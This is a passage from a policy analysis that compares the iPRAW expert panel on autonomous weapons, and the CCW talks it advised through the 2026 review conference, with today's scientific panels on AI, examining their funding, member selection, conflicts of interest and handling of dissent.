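- The German coalition agreement of 2021 promised to work to outlaw weapons "completely beyond the control of humans". iPRAW's test was whether human control was *sufficient*, and many weapons could fail that test while still being under some control.

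Under the French definition, a weapon that fires back at the source of incoming shells would presumably count as partially autonomous and escape the ban, because it does not change its strategic mission. iPRAW used the same weapon as its example of one that needs a human judgement before it fires.

These disagreements suggest that Germany did not control the panel, but also that the panel had limited influence on the government that was paying for it. Those involving Dahlmann and Dickow are weaker evidence, because the two were writing for SWP and not for iPRAW. And by 2022 Hoffberger-Pippan and her co-authors were suggesting that Germany could build its national position on the Franco-German distinction, though they criticised the restriction to "lethal" weapons because other weapons can also cause great suffering.

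Germany probably had most of its influence before the panel first met. It funded a panel on the *regulation* of autonomous weapons and attached it to the GGE. Members could argue about what kind of regulation was best, but it would have been awkward to conclude that none was needed. They were also unlikely to conclude, as a panel, that states should give up on the GGE, because Germany was invested in that forum. Reaching Critical Will's *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (2020) reports that Karklins set out his plans for the GGE at an online meeting Germany held in 2020, and Germany's *Working Paper* (2024) still called the GGE "the key international forum". Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues predicted in July 2022 that the GGE would very likely end in failure, and discussed NATO, the EU and the General Assembly as alternatives, but they did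 so in an SWP paper, a month after the panel's announced closing date.

### What the talks produced while the panel existed

In 2018 the GGE listed ten possible guiding principles. They covered the application of international humanitarian law, human responsibility and the risk of terrorists acquiring the weapons, among other things, but did not require human control. In November 2019 the CCW's member states endorsed a list of eleven. The new principle was that the operational context and the weapon's characteristics should help determine how much interaction between humans and machines is necessary.

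This was the closest an agreed text came to iPRAW's approach during the panel's lifetime. It stated that the right amount of human involvement varies with the situation. But it set no minimum, although iPRAW had asked the GGE to work on minimum requirements for human control.

The GGE was supposed to give the CCW's December 2021 review conference a substantive report on possible rules but could not agree on one, so the chair published a summary under his own responsibility. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* (2021) lists the summary's options as a binding treaty, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no further legal measures. The GGE had listed essentially the same four in 2018, and states had not ruled out any of them after three more years of talks and most of iPRAW's reports.

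Russia boycotted the GGE's March 2022 session after invading Ukraine, and iPRAW was due to close that June. By then only about 80 of the 125 member states were attending the talks, according to Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues.

### From 2023 to the review conference of 2026

The talks made more progress after the panel ended. In 2023 the member states gave the GGE a new mandate, and by July 2026 it had a draft report with a description of LAWS, several prohibitions and specific measures for human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but expressed regret that it did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited the weapons' targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships.

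The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair told a UN preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). Løvold thinks the text had been heavily watered down by then, and blames the United States and Russia.

Many countries supported a treaty before the November review conference. In late October, 163 voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports a draft mandate from the Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. About 100 countries backed binding rules, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

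Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening the key parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. On the last night, the supporters replaced "protocol" with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements", and then gave up the word "negotiate". The expert talks will continue until 2028 without treaty negotiations, and states have not decided whether any text they produce will be legally binding.

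The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, was more positive. In a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), it described the result as a mandate to begin drafting an instrument and "a significant step forward". That is fair about the drafting, since states now have a shared task and a date, but any one of them can still block the result.

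### Could more scientific advice have changed this?

Better scientific evidence probably would not have changed the outcome in November 2026. States were arguing about whether to "negotiate" and whether to mention prohibitions, and no finding about machine learning would have settled that. Russia already regarded meaningful human control as indispensable in 2022, as Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues note, but it still opposed new law. It accepted the panel's premise but rejected the conclusion, so better evidence for the premise would have made little difference.

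Good technical arguments also failed to protect individual provisions. The ICRC defended restricting targets to military objectives by nature with the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A weapon with the bus on its target list may strike it later, when only civilians are on board. In 2017, iPRAW had already used a mistaken attack on a bus to explain the risks of automated targeting. Delegates had heard such warnings for nine years when the restriction was dropped from the draft.

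The panel's advice was more likely to help resolve the dispute over "control" and "judgment", because that dispute was partly a misunderstanding. American officials objected to constant manual intervention, but iPRAW's concept of control did not require it, since designers and commanders could exercise much of the control in advance. The panel had American members and was well placed to explain this, but the dispute was still unresolved when the panel closed.

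Evidence on how well the weapons perform might have mattered more. If independent experts had been able to test whether autonomy makes attacks more precise, governments would have found it harder to oppose new rules on the grounds that it does. But armed forces hold most of the relevant data, and iPRAW could only ask for examples. Even a clear result would only have made a veto politically harder.

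Expert advice would have better prospects outside the CCW. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a separate process. The roughly 100 countries that support binding rules could write a treaty there without the consent of Russia or the United States, though it would not bind either country. The countries writing the treaty would have to decide how much human control is enough, a question iPRAW left open.

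## How iPRAW compares with today's scientific panels on AI

Nobody appears to have proposed iPRAW as a model for scientific panels on AI before. When UN advisers called for such a panel in September 2024, they modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). An important difference between the IPCC and the UN AI panel that followed is that governments do not approve the AI panel's texts. In that respect the AI panel is more like iPRAW, though it is larger, has an official mandate and is not allowed to discuss weapons.

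### The UN AI panel

On 26 August 2025, states created the UN scientific panel on AI without a vote. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, plus "thematic briefs" whenever the panel thinks they are necessary. The panel's job is to assess existing research rather than test AI systems itself.

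The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 names to the General Assembly. According to the panel's *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, the Assembly appointed the whole list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

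No more than two members of the UN AI panel may share a nationality or an employer. iPRAW would have broken that rule, since three of its members worked at SWP. The members listed in the UN panel's preliminary report (2026) come from 37 countries, including eight in Africa and four in Latin America and the Caribbean. iPRAW had one member from Africa and none from Latin America and the Caribbean.

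iPRAW's own subject is off limits. In June 2025 the draft resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states had decided to create the panel. By July the negotiators had extended the limit to everything the panel does, and the final resolution kept that wording. The panel applies it strictly. Its July report leaves out LAWS, and also the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as far as that concerns the military. The Assembly deals with military AI in a separate resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which in turn leaves out civilian AI.

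This division is awkward because much of the underlying science is the same. The panel can report on whether AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) follow their instructions. Those findings would interest any GGE delegate, but the panel is not allowed to say what they mean for weapons.

The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. They held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, and published their preliminary report on 1 July, four months after they first met. iPRAW took five months to produce its first report, which had a much narrower subject. The panel originally announced the July report as its first annual report, but now calls it a baseline for wider consultation. The next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the panel's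 *Preliminary Report* page.

In July the panel cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold between annual reports. The panel's briefs are meant to cover developments in the meantime. The panel announced its first in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) on 21 September, less than three months after the events it assessed, which Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates to between May and July. A brief on helping countries build AI capacity was out by 20 November, when it appeared in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. To publish this quickly, the panel released the September brief as an "advance unedited version".

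The panel also has a guaranteed audience, which iPRAW lacked. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others that the same resolution created. Its co-chairs can also take questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. But the Dialogue lasts at most two days and makes no binding rules, whereas the delegates iPRAW reached were in a position to write a treaty.

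One person connects the two panels. Amandeep Singh Gill, who chaired the GGE when iPRAW started, now coordinates the UN AI panel's secretariat.

### Two panels that single governments started

The International AI Safety Report assesses research on the safety of advanced AI. Britain announced it at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. A second report was out by February 2026, and Bengio told ministers that the main change since the first was the rapid rise of AI agents, as summarised in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

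Governments have a limited say in this report. The 30 countries Britain invited to the summit each nominated someone to an advisory panel, as did the UN and the EU. Canada, for example, nominated its chief science adviser. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) describes the panel members' role as advising the chair on the content and promoting the findings at home. The report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies.

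Bengio leads both the UN AI panel's assessment and the International AI Safety Report, so policymakers should be careful about treating them as independent opinions. The panel's July report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report, including for one of its main themes, the "evidence dilemma," in which governments can either act now on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late.

The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain is closer to iPRAW in subject, though it covers military AI in general, not just weapons that select targets. The Netherlands started it in 2023. It has an expert advisory group alongside its commissioners. The members listed by HCSS (2024), a think tank in The Hague, include Ingvild Bode, who studies how autonomous weapons change international norms. In 2025 the commission published a report with recommendations to states.

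In the table, a dash marks a point that is unconfirmed.

| | iPRAW | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report | Global Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | SWP and APL organised it | UN General Assembly | UK government | Dutch government |
| Funder | German Foreign Office | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | – | – |
| Selection | Undisclosed | Open call, Secretary-General's list, Assembly vote | Britain chose the chair; governments, the UN and the EU nominated advisers | – |
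| Size | About 20 | 40 | Chair and writers, with advisers from 30 countries, the UN and the EU | – |
| Mandate | Advise the GGE on LAWS | Assess civilian AI | Assess the safety of advanced AI | Advise on military AI |
| Recommends policy? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Disagreement | Aimed for consensus and promised to highlight major debates | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point | – | – |
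| Publications | Nine main papers in four years | Annual report plus briefs | Interim report in 2024, full reports in 2025 and 2026 | Report in 2025 |

### Who pays and who chooses

A panel with a single sponsor can move quickly. Britain had an interim report six months after announcing its project, and iPRAW was about as quick. The UN took 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to a preliminary report, because states first had to negotiate a resolution and then appoint the members. But having a single sponsor can also raise the kind of suspicion that iPRAW faced over Germany's sponsorship.

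Having several donors helps only if none dominates, and outsiders can't tell whether one dominates the UN AI panel's funding. Under the resolution, contributions are voluntary and donors should make them public. The panel names its four donors, Germany again among them, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that it gives no amounts or conditions. They also note that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They want donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody can link a government's money to a particular piece of work. That would be an improvement, but the panel's income would still be insecure, because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources", which leaves it reliant on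 donors for anything more.

Organisers who choose a panel's members themselves can recruit for a purpose, as iPRAW's organisers seem to have done by recruiting experts from the states most opposed to new law. When states appoint the members, the panel gains official standing, but the appointments become political. The United States called the UN AI panel an "overreach" of the UN's mandate and, according to the Inquirer, complained about "the nontransparent way" its members were chosen. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated.

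The American complaint about transparency has some basis. The Assembly voted on a finished list of 40 names for 40 seats, so the UN Secretariat and the agencies that reviewed the applications had effectively chosen the members already. Still, outsiders know the criteria, the number of applicants and which bodies reviewed them, none of which iPRAW disclosed. The voting rule also mattered, because under the CCW's consensus rule the United States could have blocked the appointments alone.

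In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published Tony Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, which discusses how much influence governments should have over a scientific panel. Oweke, who had earlier negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments ignore scientists who take no account of political realities, but that too much government involvement makes the science less credible. At the IPCC, governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary. An assessment takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

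In the negotiations over the UN AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence and largely got their way. States could not agree on detailed procedures, so the panel has to write its own. Oweke thinks the panel can earn political legitimacy by being open about those procedures and representing diverse views, and scientific credibility by rigorously selecting evidence and reviewing drafts.

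This list is reasonable, but it omits an advantage of the IPCC's slow method. Governments that have approved a summary line by line find it harder to dismiss later. No government has approved iPRAW's reports or anything the UN AI panel has written, so a state that dislikes the findings can ignore them.

### Conflicts of interest

States agreed more easily that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke doubts that it is, since four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. iPRAW had no such members.

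Candidates for the UN AI panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not require anyone to publish them, and Tucker and colleagues found no members' declarations in the July report. They describe three existing approaches. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues prefer the European Medicines Agency's approach, along with a committee and rules on when a member must step aside. Their own article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

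Their concern soon looked justified. On 25 September 2026, four days after the first brief, Ahmed (2026) reported in the British newspaper *Byline Times* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose AI it had assessed. According to the article's headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Such ties do not prove that anyone altered a finding. A donor who paid for an AI company's early work may also fund the company's critics, and many leading AI researchers have taken money from the industry. But if the panel had published the declarations when it appointed its co-chairs in March, readers could have judged the ties, and a newspaper would have had little to reveal.

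Barring everyone with industry links would deprive the panel of knowledge, because companies build the most capable systems and hold much of the data about them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise before states had settled the design. The main committee would consist of experts without direct ties to industry or government. Industry and civil society would each have an advisory council, and a working group could include up to three specialists with industry links. This seems better than the present arrangement, because company employees could supply facts without voting on conclusions about their employers.

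Following iPRAW's model would not solve the problem of evidence. Tucker and colleagues object that the AI panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems but relies on their benchmark scores. iPRAW had much the same difficulty with armed forces, because a panel that does no testing has to rely on those who do.

### Advising, assessing and disagreeing

iPRAW was free to recommend policy and to comment on the GGE's draft, which is the kind of help delegates can use the same afternoon. The risk was that a government opposed to new rules would see the panel as one more campaigner.

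The UN AI panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase the resolution does not define. In theory, this should make its findings acceptable to governments that disagree about regulation. The United States still objected, before the panel had written anything. The requirement is also hard to meet. In July the panel wrote that companies, states and scientists need a more sustained way to talk to each other, and called a UN-based platform "one promising option". That is very close to a recommendation, and such a platform would give a larger role to the UN, which hosts the panel.

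Even a panel that avoids recommendations has to choose what to emphasise, and that choice may not be neutral. Tucker and colleagues complain that the July report gave most prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, and less to the everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this matches the research interests of some prominent members. The panel may have had good reasons, but it did not explain how it ranked the topics.

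The panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to voluntary commitments, and found little evidence about which of them work. It plans a brief on the subject. Comparing how well these instruments have worked would go beyond describing them and help a government choose between them, without the panel recommending any.

The UN AI panel has so far done little better than iPRAW at documenting disagreement. It says its mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement, but its July report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. An earlier report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, carried almost the same disclaimer, with "majority" in place of "broad".

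Tucker and colleagues accuse the panel of smoothing over its differences. That is partly unfair, because the July report has a section on questions that science cannot yet answer, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. But that section covers uncertainty in the research, and readers still cannot see where the 40 members disagreed or how many of them supported a given sentence.

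The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative had suggested deciding by two-thirds vote and noting dissent in the text. If dissent is recorded, a panel can make a clear statement without unanimous agreement, and readers can see which conclusions are contested. But a hostile government can also quote the dissent. If two of 40 members dissent from a finding, its delegate can truthfully tell a meeting that the experts are divided. Publishing the size of the majority and the dissenters' reasons would make this tactic less effective, though it would not prevent it.

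### How long a panel lasts and how openly it works

The UN AI panel may not be permanent, although it describes itself as "a standing United Nations mechanism". The General Assembly may decide whether to continue it at a review of the Global Digital Compact planned for 2027, less than two years after the panel's first meeting. The members' terms run until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

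A panel that needs renewal has a reason to avoid offending the states that will decide on it. A fixed end date reduces that pressure, but the panel may close just when it could be useful, as iPRAW did a year before the GGE received the mandate under which the GGE's draft finally took shape. The difference can be small in practice, since iPRAW continued for more than three years past its original end date.

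Tucker and colleagues also want the UN AI panel to publish meeting summaries, records of its deliberations, the evidence it receives and its replies to outside reviewers. The evidence and replies show how the panel reached a conclusion without revealing which member said what, so iPRAW could have published both without breaking the Chatham House Rule. Publishing records of deliberations is riskier for researchers whose governments dislike dissent. Members of the UN AI panel have promised not to take instructions from any government, but that promise does little to protect them from a government that objects to what it reads in the records.
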